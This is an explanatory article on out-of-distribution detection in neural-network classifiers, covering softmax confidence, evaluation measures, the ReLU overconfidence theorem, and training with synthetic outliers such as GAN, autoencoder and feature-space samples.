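# Training penalties and gradient measures for detecting inputs unlike a neural network's training data

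## The detection task, its measures and the softmax baseline

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from a different source than the data the model learned from. The task arises mainly with classifiers, because an ordinary classifier has no way to decline an input. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, often with a probability near 100%. Nobody can tell from the label alone that it is worthless, which matters when a network reads medical scans or steers a vehicle.

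Post hoc detectors take a trained network as it is and compute a number from its outputs, internal activations or gradients. Others change the training, usually by adding a term to the loss that makes unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise.

Several neighbouring fields work on nearly the same problem under other names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) separates them mostly by what the training data contain. In anomaly detection, the training set may contain a few abnormal samples. In novelty detection, it is clean and treated as a single class. Open-set recognition trains on some classes of a dataset and tests on the rest. OOD detection also has several training classes but usually takes its unfamiliar inputs from another dataset. The boundaries are loose, and the fields share methods.

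### Inside the classifier

A classifier for K classes works in two stages. A stack of layers turns the input x (3,072 numbers for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels) into a feature vector z, the activations of a late layer. A final linear layer multiplies z by a weight matrix and adds an offset, which gives K raw class scores, the logits f₁, f₂ and so on. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

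pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them. Because the exponential grows quickly, modest gaps give lopsided probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 5 gives it 0.993. The probabilities sum to one over the known classes, with no entry for "none of these". Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. This loss includes no term for inputs outside the training set.

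Detection methods often use two kinds of gradient. An input gradient is the derivative of a network output, or of a score computed from the outputs, with respect to the input. It has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the output or score changes with that pixel. A parameter gradient is the derivative of a loss with respect to the weights, with one entry per weight. Training uses it to update the network. A test input has no label, so a detector built on the parameter gradient needs a substitute target, such as the network's own prediction or equal probability for every class.

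KL divergence to uniform measures how far the predicted probabilities are from equal. In one direction it is Σ pₖ log(K pₖ), which is zero when every class gets 1/K and reaches log K (2.30 for ten classes) when one class gets all the probability. With the distributions swapped, it is −Σ (1/K) log(K pₖ), which is also zero when the probabilities are equal but grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. Minimising the swapped form is the same as minimising cross-entropy against a uniform label.

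The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, inputs 0.1 apart cannot produce outputs more than 0.3 apart. For a smooth function with a single output, the constant equals the maximum length of the input gradient over all inputs. A training term that limits the input gradient therefore also limits the stretching, at least at the points where the term is applied.

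### Scoring, flagging and measuring

Every detector discussed here reduces an input to one number, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. Here, a higher score means a more familiar input, and the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold. Some papers use the opposite sign. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on images of plant diseases, defines its scores so that higher means more likely OOD. This choice doesn't affect the results as long as the measures follow the same convention. The threshold normally comes from in-distribution data alone, because an operator rarely has examples of the OOD inputs that the detector will encounter.

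AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Suppose a detector gives five in-distribution inputs the scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and gives five OOD inputs the scores 0.98, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50. The in-distribution input at 0.99 outscores all five OOD inputs, those at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 outscore four each, and the one at 0.60 outscores two. In-distribution inputs therefore score higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

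AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has a single threshold. A threshold of 0.90 accepts four of the five in-distribution inputs, a true positive rate of 80%, and one of the five OOD inputs, a false positive rate of 20%. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs; lower is better. Five inputs are too few to reach exactly 95%, but accepting the fifth in-distribution input means lowering the threshold to 0.60, which also accepts three of the five OOD inputs and triples the false positive rate to 60%. Some papers instead report the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate, which is 100% minus FPR95.

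AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested its confidence as a detector on SVHN, a set of house-number images. The AUROC was 85%, which sounds respectable, but the FPR95 was 78%, meaning the network accepted most of the house numbers at that threshold.

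Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, though their frequency affects how useful a detector is in practice. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs produces about 50 false alarms for every OOD input. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on this proportion, and many older papers report it alongside AUROC.

### Distribution, manifold and what the detectors compute

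*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) describes the task as telling apart two distributions, one that supplies the training data and one that appears only at test time. When the two overlap, perfect detection is impossible because the same input could have come from either. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better than chance performance without assumptions about which OOD inputs are relevant. A benchmark figure therefore measures performance only on the OOD sets in that benchmark.

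The kind of difference that matters also varies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the label stays valid (a photograph becomes a cartoon), from semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the network was not trained on. Semantic shift is the usual target. Inputs that resemble the training classes are called near-OOD, and those that clearly don't are called far-OOD.

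OOD inputs can also be described geometrically. Almost every combination of 3,072 pixel values looks like static, and real photographs occupy only a thin region of the space of possible images, which researchers call a manifold. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines an OOD input as one that lies off the manifold from which the images of interest come. An input off the training manifold is also out of distribution in the statistical sense, because the training distribution puts no probability there. But the distribution can also change while every input stays on the manifold, for example if a second hospital sends the same kinds of scan in quite different proportions. Such a change may be detectable only across many inputs, whereas being off the manifold is a property of a single input.

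No detector measures the manifold itself, because nobody has a formula for it. A generative model fitted to the training data can assign higher density to OOD images than to images like those it trained on, so the direct approach of flagging inputs with low estimated density can miss OOD images. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that this happens when the OOD images are simpler than the training images, as handwritten digits are simpler than photographs of clothing. The simpler images lie on a manifold of lower dimension, where the model's density can form a very sharp peak. The density at the peak is high, but the peak covers so little volume that it contains almost no probability.

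Detectors built on classifiers use stand-ins instead: the confidence of the prediction, the distance between feature vectors, or a gradient. Li and colleagues argue that the most common stand-ins are the wrong quantities. Confidence measures uncertainty about which known label applies. Feature distance measures whether the activations are unusual, but training doesn't require a classifier to develop features that separate its classes from anything else. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A feature-distance score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, because the features for dogs overlapped those for cats.

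The opposite error, high uncertainty on an in-distribution input, also occurs. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection used to train image classifiers, contain several objects, so a network's uncertainty about the label is justified. Uncertainty scores separated these in-distribution images from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues conclude that no adjustment of the scores can fix this. Their examples show that such errors occur with ordinary networks and photographs, but how often they occur depends on the OOD inputs, and the scores often do well on far-OOD tests.

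### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest stand-in is the probability of the top class, max pₖ, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2017, proposed it as a baseline and set out much of the testing procedure that later work follows. They took classifiers trained in the normal way for images, text and speech, computed the score on the test set and on inputs from elsewhere, and reported how well it separated the two groups. Some of their results, in per cent:

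| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SUN, photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | notMNIST, characters in typefaces | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
| Newswire (part-of-speech tagging) | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
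| Newswire (part-of-speech tagging) | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |

The weblog result, the worst in the table, is an early example of the near-OOD difficulty. Hendrycks and Gimpel marked those examples as "atypically close" to the training distribution, and the tagger labels one word at a time, so the detector had to judge single words that may look much the same in a blog and a news report. They also tried an auxiliary decoder, which did better than the softmax score on speech and digits. These results come from small networks of a decade ago, but the softmax score is still in use. *RankOOD* (2025) lists it with an average AUROC of 86.2% and FPR95 of 42.0% over three image training sets.

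AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can be far too confident on every input and still separate noise from digits, provided it is usually more confident on the digits. The MNIST row for Gaussian noise shows this. The classifier is 91% confident on noise, which is much too high, but it is more confident on the digit in 90% of digit-noise pairs. In the tests by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary MNIST network averaged 99.1% confidence on test digits, well above 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried KL divergence to uniform as the score and got closely similar results.

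Why the order should come out right at all is less obvious, since training never asked for it. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, traced it to the feature vector. Leaving the offset aside, each logit is a product of three terms:

fₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θₖ

Here wₖ is the weight vector for class k and θₖ is the angle between wₖ and z. A shorter feature vector shrinks all the logit gaps by the same factor and flattens the probabilities. Halving its length reduces a gap of 4 between two classes to 2, which lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. Confidence also depends on the angles. In a well-trained network, the class vectors point in spread-out directions and the features of each class line up with that class's vector. A feature vector that lines up with none of them gives lower confidence.

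Unfamiliar images tend to produce both effects. A convolutional filter gives its largest output when a patch of the image matches the pattern in its weights, and training tunes the late filters to patterns that distinguish the training classes. An image without those patterns activates few late filters strongly, and an image with some of them tends to combine them in unusual ways. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives a similar account, in which novel objects get lower logits because fewer features respond strongly.

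Pearce and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on MNIST digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, then feeding it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that the network classified with the highest confidence were noisy but recognisably shared features with the digits of the predicted class.

In their other experiment, they examined where the score fails. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. A softmax-based score averaged 88.4% AUROC, and a density model fitted to the feature vectors averaged 92.6%. They used the 4.2-point difference to estimate how much AUROC is lost to two faults of the softmax. Some OOD inputs land in regions of even higher confidence than the training data, and some training images are ambiguous. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, which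 occurs when OOD inputs have the same feature vectors as training images. No score computed from those features could detect such inputs. This split assumes that the density model was accurate; if it was not, some of the 7.4 points have other causes. The split also varied greatly by dataset. Overlap accounted for 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST, where the softmax faults accounted for 9.7.

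Some of the information in the feature vector never reaches the logits. *CORE* (2026) splits z into a part that lies along the classifier's weight vectors and a remainder at right angles to all of them. Changing the remainder does not change any logit. An OOD image that differs from a familiar one only in the remainder therefore gets the same confidence, and no score computed from the logits alone can separate the two.

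### Confidence far from the training data

On benchmark images, confidence usually falls for unfamiliar inputs. But Hein and colleagues proved that, for a large class of networks, confidence must rise again if the input moves far enough from the training data.

Their theorem concerns networks whose activation functions are all ReLU, max(0, t), or its leaky variant. These networks can include fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling. On each region of input space, such a network is a linear map plus an offset, f(x) = Vx + b, with V and b depending on the region. Suppose V has no two identical rows in any region. Identical rows would make the logits of two classes change together throughout that region. Then for almost every input x, the softmax probability of some class at the point ax, and so the classifier's confidence, tends to 1 as the factor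 a grows.

The proof is short. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. With the pattern of on and off units fixed, the network is a chain of matrix multiplications, which collapses into one matrix V and one offset b. The patterns cut input space into finitely many regions, all of them convex. A straight ray that leaves a convex region can never enter it again, and there are only finitely many regions to pass through, so the ray must end up in one of them and stay there. From that point on the logits along the ray are

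f(ax) = a·Vx + b

and the gap between two classes changes in proportion to a, apart from a constant. Let class k have the largest entry in Vx. Its lead over every other class grows without bound, and its probability, 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), goes to 1. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest entry.

A two-class example shows how quickly confidence rises with a. If Vx = (2, 1) and b = 0, the logits are 2a and a, so the gap is a. The confidence is 0.73 at a = 1 and 0.99995 at a = 10. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides the logits by a constant, only delays this rise. With a temperature of 10, the confidence reaches 0.99995 at a = 100.

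The result depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues contrast it with radial basis function networks, where each logit is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training points and decay with distance. Far from all of those points, every logit is close to zero and each class gets a probability of about 1/K, as one would want. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the negative result by letting a single input feature grow instead of scaling the whole input. They showed, under mild conditions, that predictive entropy and several other uncertainty measures settle at a fixed level, including when they come from an ensemble of networks. In their two-dimensional example, the input gradient of the entropy also shrinks far from the data, except along the decision boundaries.

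How much this matters for images is debatable. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an input cannot grow without bound and the theorem does not apply directly. Pearce and colleagues argue that magnified inputs are obvious outliers in a two-dimensional plot but do not typically turn up among photographs. In their measurements, feature overlap accounted for more of the failures than magnification did.

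Experiments by Hein and colleagues suggest that the bounded range of pixel values offers limited protection. They multiplied images of uniform random noise by the smallest factor that raised the confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then brought the pixel values back into the valid range, and for each of the four training sets, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. When they searched near a noise image for the variant with the highest confidence, the ordinary networks gave it a mean confidence of 99.9% or more, and AUROC fell to between 0 and 4%, far below chance. Because these inputs come from a deliberate search, they provide little evidence about the error rate on naturally occurring images, but they do show that valid images of pure noise can get higher confidence than real data.

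*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one layer-normalisation layer anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the expected output bounded however far the input moves. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a regression loss. Small networks with layer normalisation behaved the same way on one-dimensional problems, with outputs that levelled off where those of a plain ReLU network continued in a straight line. In a classifier, bounded logits would stop the confidence from reaching 1 in the limit, but it could still be high, since a gap of 10 between the logits of two classes gives a confidence of 0.99995.

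## Training on distorted or generated samples

Training a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs requires examples of them. Some researchers use real images from other datasets, while others distort the training data or generate new samples. Creating examples avoids the need to find a suitable dataset, but they may not resemble any input the network receives in use.

### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel ended their paper on the softmax baseline with a detector that beat it, which they called an abnormality module. They first gave a classifier a decoder, extra layers that reconstruct the input from the classifier's activations, and trained the two together on ordinary examples. Then they froze both and added a small scorer, which receives the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction. They trained the scorer to tell clean training examples from distorted ones,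 and its output is the detection score.

Their main test used a speech classifier that names the sound in each short frame of a recording. The distorted training examples were recordings with white, pink or brown noise added at various volumes. For the test, they mixed the recordings with noise from airports, cars, restaurants, trains and other real places, and also included a set of Chinese speech. The softmax score averaged an AUROC of 80%, and the module averaged 97%. With restaurant noise, the softmax score reached 68% and the module 95%. Because the test noises differed from the training noises, the module can't simply have memorised the noises it was trained on. Its lowest result was 90%, on the Chinese speech, which is not noise.

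The softmax score did poorly here because the noise barely affected the classifier. Its error rate was 29.7% on clean frames and 30.4% on distorted ones, so its confidence would not be expected to fall much. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, similar noise more than doubled a recurrent network's transcription errors, and the softmax score reached 98% or more for every type of noise. A confidence score detects distortions that disrupt classification, but the module could also detect distortions that had little effect on the error rate.

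For MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the scorer on blurred, rotated and noisy digits. Average AUROC over five test sets rose from 93% to 100%. One was pure Gaussian noise, which is close to one of the training distortions, but the others included typeface letters and shrunken photographs. MNIST is an easy dataset, though, with plain backgrounds and little variety.

Distorted examples were much less useful when a classifier learned from them directly. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), a paper mainly about real outliers, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich added noise to images and trained a classifier to treat the results as unfamiliar. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before. The abnormality module may have avoided this problem because its scorer received reconstruction errors instead of raw pixels, although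 the two experiments also differ in data and architecture.

### The confidence loss

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, published at ICLR in 2018, kept the softmax score and changed the classifier's training so that the score would work better. (The citation "Lee et al. 2018" can also mean the same four authors' paper on Mahalanobis distance, a separate method.) Their confidence loss has two parts:

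L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ p(x))]

E_in is an average over labelled training examples, and E_out is an average over outliers. p(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities, and U is the uniform distribution. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second, weighted by β, is the KL divergence between p(x) and U, in the form that has no upper limit.

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives an outlier a top probability of 0.91 and each of the other classes 0.01. The KL term is then

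−(1/10) · [log(10 × 0.91) + 9 · log(10 × 0.01)] ≈ 1.85 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. Nearly all of it comes from the nine small probabilities. If the network becomes less sure, with 0.55 for the top class and 0.05 for each of the others, the term falls to 0.45. At equal probabilities it is 0. The derivative of the term with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1/10, which in the first case is 0.81 for the top class and −0.09 for each of the others. A training step therefore lowers the top logit and raises the rest, and the push fades as the probabilities even out.

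The confidence loss works only as well as the outliers used in training, and no dataset can represent everything that is not a training image. Lee and colleagues used a two-dimensional experiment to argue for outliers close to the training data. They drew two classes from Gaussian distributions inside a square 100 units wide and trained a small network with the confidence loss. When they scattered 100 outliers over the whole square, the network remained overconfident in the areas around the classes. When they instead drew the 100 outliers from a square only 40 units wide, the network was confident on the two classes and unsure everywhere else, including the parts of the large square that contained no outliers.

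The smaller square has 16% of the area, so the same number of points covered it about six times as densely. Lee and colleagues expected that the large square would also have worked with enough points. But an image space has thousands of dimensions, too many to cover evenly, so they hoped that low confidence at the edge of the data would spread outwards by itself.

### A generator for boundary samples

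To get outliers near the data without collecting them, Lee and colleagues modified a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks with opposed goals. A generator G turns random numbers into images. A discriminator D estimates the probability that an image comes from the training set. In an ordinary GAN, the contest drives the generator towards images that look like the training data. Lee and colleagues added a term at the front of the objective:

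min over G, max over D:  β · E_G[KL(U ‖ p(x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

The second and third terms come from the ordinary GAN. The discriminator raises them by giving training images values near 1 and generated images values near 0. The generator affects only the averages over its own images, E_G, and lowers the third term by producing images that the discriminator rates as real. The added KL term is small when the classifier gives all classes similar probabilities for a generated image, so it steers the generator away from clear examples of any class.

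Only images near the edge of the training data do reasonably well on both the discriminator and KL terms. If a digit generator produces a perfect 7, the image passes the discriminator, but the classifier labels it with high confidence, so the KL term is large. If it produces static, a suitably trained classifier may assign low confidence, but the discriminator easily detects the image as generated. In a two-dimensional test with two Gaussian clusters, an ordinary GAN generated points inside the clusters, while the modified GAN generated points around their edges. On MNIST, the modified GAN made less convincing digits, though some of its images still looked like new digits.

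Lee and colleagues justify the KL term by treating the classifier's confidence as a rough measure of the density of the training data. This is reasonable near the data, but Hein and colleagues' theorem shows that it can fail badly farther away.

Lee and colleagues trained the generator and classifier together because the generator's training depends on the classifier making low-confidence predictions on outliers, which the classifier learns to do from generated images. Each round has three updates. First, the discriminator learns to separate a batch of training images from a batch of generated ones. The generator is then updated to lower the KL term and make its images harder for the discriminator to tell from training images. Finally, the classifier is updated to reduce the confidence loss, using labelled training images for the cross-entropy and generated images for the KL term. Lee and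 colleagues state that the procedure is guaranteed to converge because it steadily lowers the objective, but the discriminator's update is designed to raise the objective, so the guarantee doesn't follow.

Another problem is that the generator and the classifier both lower the KL term. The generator does so by producing images for which the classifier's predictions are already uncertain, but the classifier would learn more from outliers that wrongly get confident predictions. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018) reversed this part of the design, training the generator to produce such outliers.

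### The results on photographs

Lee and colleagues tested the loss with a 13-layer version of VGGNet, a convolutional network. They first used real images as outliers, with CIFAR-10 photographs for a network trained on SVHN house numbers and SVHN images for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then used the joint GAN version, with no outside images in the loss. The table gives true negative rates in per cent (100 minus FPR95), so higher is better. TinyImageNet contains photographs of many kinds of object, and LSUN contains scenes.

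| Training data | OOD test images | Cross-entropy only | Confidence loss, real outliers | Joint GAN version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 (used as outliers) | 90.1 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 (used as outliers) | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 |

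With SVHN as the training data, detection is close to perfect, because house numbers are all alike and the CIFAR-10 outliers are varied enough to represent other photographs. The results with CIFAR-10 as the training data are more informative. A network that had seen house numbers as outliers rejected nearly all house numbers, but its rejection rate for LSUN scenes fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. The joint version raised that rate to 39.1%, but it still accepted about six LSUN images in ten. Neither version noticeably reduced classification accuracy.

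Lee and colleagues also mapped the input gradient for the predicted class. An ordinary network gave sharp maps for both familiar and unfamiliar images. In the SVHN networks trained with the confidence loss, the gradient almost vanished on unfamiliar images. This would be expected if the network gives all classes equal probability throughout a neighbourhood of the image, because a small change in any pixel then doesn't change the output.

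The size of the gains is harder to trust because of how Lee and colleagues chose their settings. For each OOD dataset, they used 1,000 held-out images to choose among 126 combinations of β (21 values), batch size (two) and learning rate (three), and they reported the best test result for each method. They describe the joint version as trained only on in-distribution data. That is true of the loss, but they chose the settings using images from the same source that the detector was supposed to flag. An operator who had 1,000 such images could make better use of them by training on them as outliers.

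The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was also a weak baseline. It classified 80% of test images correctly, and its confidence separated CIFAR-10 from LSUN with an AUROC of 40.7%, below chance. The joint version reached 75.1%. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already reported an AUROC of 95% using plain softmax scores from a network that classified 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly. They used a different set of scene photographs as OOD data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the joint version's gain could be due to the weak baseline.

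An optional term that discourages the generator from producing similar images gave mixed results. It raised the rejection rate on LSUN from 39.1% to 49.1%. On SVHN, it cut the rejection rate from 25.4% to 13.2%, slightly below the rate for the network trained without outliers, but raised AUROC from 66.8% to 69.5%. Lee and colleagues left the term out of their main method.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich later reran the GAN method with the published code, but trained one network for all the OOD test sets instead of tuning separately for each. In their comparison, real and varied outliers gave large gains over GAN samples. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, tested the GAN method on CIFAR-10 against six OOD sets. With WideResNet, its FPR95 was better than the plain softmax score's, at 37.3% against 51.1%, though its AUROC was slightly lower. With DenseNet, it did much worse than softmax,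 with an FPR95 of 83.7% against 48.7% and a near-chance AUROC of 54.1% against 92.5%. Du and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had less reason to tune this one, but such a large drop with a change of architecture still shows that the method is fragile.

### Confidence beyond the boundary samples

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, disputed the assumption that if confidence is low at the edge of the data, it is also low farther away. The confidence loss changes a ReLU network's weights but not its architecture, so Hein and colleagues' theorem still applies. For confidence to be low far from the data, two or more classes would have to tie for the fastest-growing logit in every unbounded region of input space, and no term in the loss enforces such a tie.

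The KL term can lower confidence at an outlier but leave the network confident further out. Suppose that in a network with two classes, A's logit leads B's by 5 at a cluster of class A, and the KL term brings the lead down to 0 at an outlier 3 units away. If the lead keeps changing at the same rate for another 3 units in the same direction, B leads by 5 and the confidence is back to 0.993, now for the wrong class. The network could keep the logits level beyond the outlier, but without training samples there, the loss is the same either way.

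Vernekar and colleagues found this behaviour in practice. They placed two Gaussian clusters 20 units apart, trained a network on outliers close around them, and tested it on points from a square 100 units wide. The network made highly confident predictions for many distant points. Changing the number of hidden units or the input dimension didn't remove the effect. The effect was milder with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded.

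Lee and colleagues had used the same sort of network and a square of the same size, and had found low confidence everywhere away from the classes. But their nearby outliers filled a square 40 units wide, while Vernekar and colleagues kept theirs close to the clusters. The wider coverage may explain the better result. When Vernekar and colleagues spread their training outliers over the whole large square, the confidence loss worked well.

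Vernekar and colleagues also criticized the GAN. Lee and colleagues had shown that their generator finds the edges of two clusters, but they had first trained the classifier on outliers scattered around those clusters. The classifier therefore already had the information the generator was supposed to supply, and could guide the generator to the edges. When Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment without first training on outliers, the generated points lay close to the data after much tuning, but they covered only parts of the boundary and resembled one another. Since the method misses parts of a boundary in two dimensions, it is unlikely to cover one in thousands of dimensions.

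Vernekar and colleagues add a reject class, an extra output for outliers. On the line through class A, the reject logit might be 5 below the highest class logit at the cluster and 5 above it at the outlier. If the logits continue in the same direction, this gap keeps growing beyond the outlier. High confidence far from the data is then harmless, because the network is increasingly confident in rejecting the input. In the two-dimensional test, the reject class caught the distant points that the confidence loss had missed. The researchers say they cannot guarantee this outcome, which depends on how well the outliers surround the data.

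Lee and colleagues had tried an extra class and found it worse. With CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN house numbers as outliers, the extra class caught 99.6% of house numbers but none of the LSUN scenes at the usual threshold. Its AUROC on LSUN was 5.6%, against 34.8% for the confidence loss. An AUROC of 5.6% means the network almost always rated an LSUN scene as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 photograph. House numbers lie to one side of the CIFAR-10 images and don't surround them, so the failure is consistent with the condition that Vernekar and colleagues set.

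Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that the objection is weaker for images because pixel values are bounded. They point out that a confident prediction requires one logit to exceed the others by a large enough margin, not an infinite one. Their evidence that training near the boundary allows such a margin comes from two-dimensional data, not photographs.

### Outliers from a model of the manifold

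Later in 2019, most of the same group proposed a way to produce outliers that do surround the data. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) replaced the GAN with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image of a known class into a few numbers and decodes them back into an image. The decoded images lie on a surface that approximates the training manifold.

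They used this model to make two kinds of outlier. The first kind lies just off the manifold. The derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to its inputs give the directions along the manifold, and any direction perpendicular to all of them leads away from it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and the model compressed it to 8 numbers, which leaves 776 perpendicular directions. They moved each training image a random distance, between 0.1 and 1, in a perpendicular direction, which mostly altered the background. The second kind lies on the manifold but at the edge of a class. They found the distance from the centre of the compressed codes within which 95% of the training data fell, then decoded codes at exactly that distance, which mostly altered the object itself.

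They then trained a classifier with a reject class on both kinds and compared it with the GAN version of the confidence loss. The same paper also gives results for the plain softmax score. Some of the AUROC figures, in per cent:

| Training data | OOD inputs | Reject class, autoencoder samples | Confidence loss, GAN samples | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 99.6 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
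| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 98.7 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian noise | 99.8 | 95.8 | 80.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST, classes 5–9 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 | MNIST, digits 5–9 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 94.2 |

The new samples help a great deal on most tests, while training on the GAN samples sometimes leaves the network worse than training without outliers. On unseen digits, the test most like the training data, the plain softmax score beat both. Vernekar and colleagues improved on the earlier procedure by not tuning for each OOD set, but they did choose settings using typeface letters as the OOD data for MNIST and handwritten letters for Fashion-MNIST. They tested only small greyscale images and left CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for later. Sampling perpendicular directions would take far more computation on those datasets. Covering 776 directions around every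 training image already takes a lot, although a few samples per image were enough on MNIST.

### Outliers in feature space

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) generates feature vectors instead of images. Feature vectors have far fewer dimensions than images, and the classifier has already arranged them by class. Du and colleagues designed VOS for object detectors, networks that find and label each object in a picture, and also tried it on ordinary classifiers.

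During training, VOS keeps the feature vectors of the 1,000 most recent objects of each class. It computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, which define a Gaussian distribution for each class. It then draws 10,000 random vectors from each distribution and keeps only the least likely one as a virtual outlier. This vector goes directly into the final linear layer, which computes logits from it as it would from an image's feature vector.

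The training term uses the energy score, which is the log of the summed exponentials of the logits. The score is higher for more familiar inputs, and a small extra network converts it into a probability that the input is familiar. Training raises this probability for real objects and lowers it for virtual outliers. At test time, the same probability is the detection score. Energy has an advantage over softmax confidence here because it depends on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them.

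In one test, a detector was trained on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of everyday object, and tested on unknown objects from the COCO collection. FPR95 was 47.5% with VOS, 60.9% with GAN images and 71.0% with the softmax score. On CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets, VOS reached 24.9% on WideResNet and 22.5% on DenseNet, where the GAN method's performance had collapsed. An energy score with no outlier training reached 33.0% and 27.4% on the same two networks, so the virtual outliers contributed less than a comparison with softmax suggests.

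Du and colleagues also varied the source of the outliers. On the COCO test, VOS reached an AUROC of 88.7%, GAN images 83.7% and real outlier images 90.2%. Plain Gaussian noise reached 86.0%, which is evidence against the view that outliers must lie at the boundary to be useful. Noise added to real feature vectors reached only 68.0%. A reject class trained on the same virtual outliers raised FPR95 from 47.5% to 65.3%, and from 44.3% to 53.0% on a dataset of driving scenes. Vernekar and colleagues' remedy therefore did not help in this setting, though it was compared with an energy-based term rather than the confidence loss.

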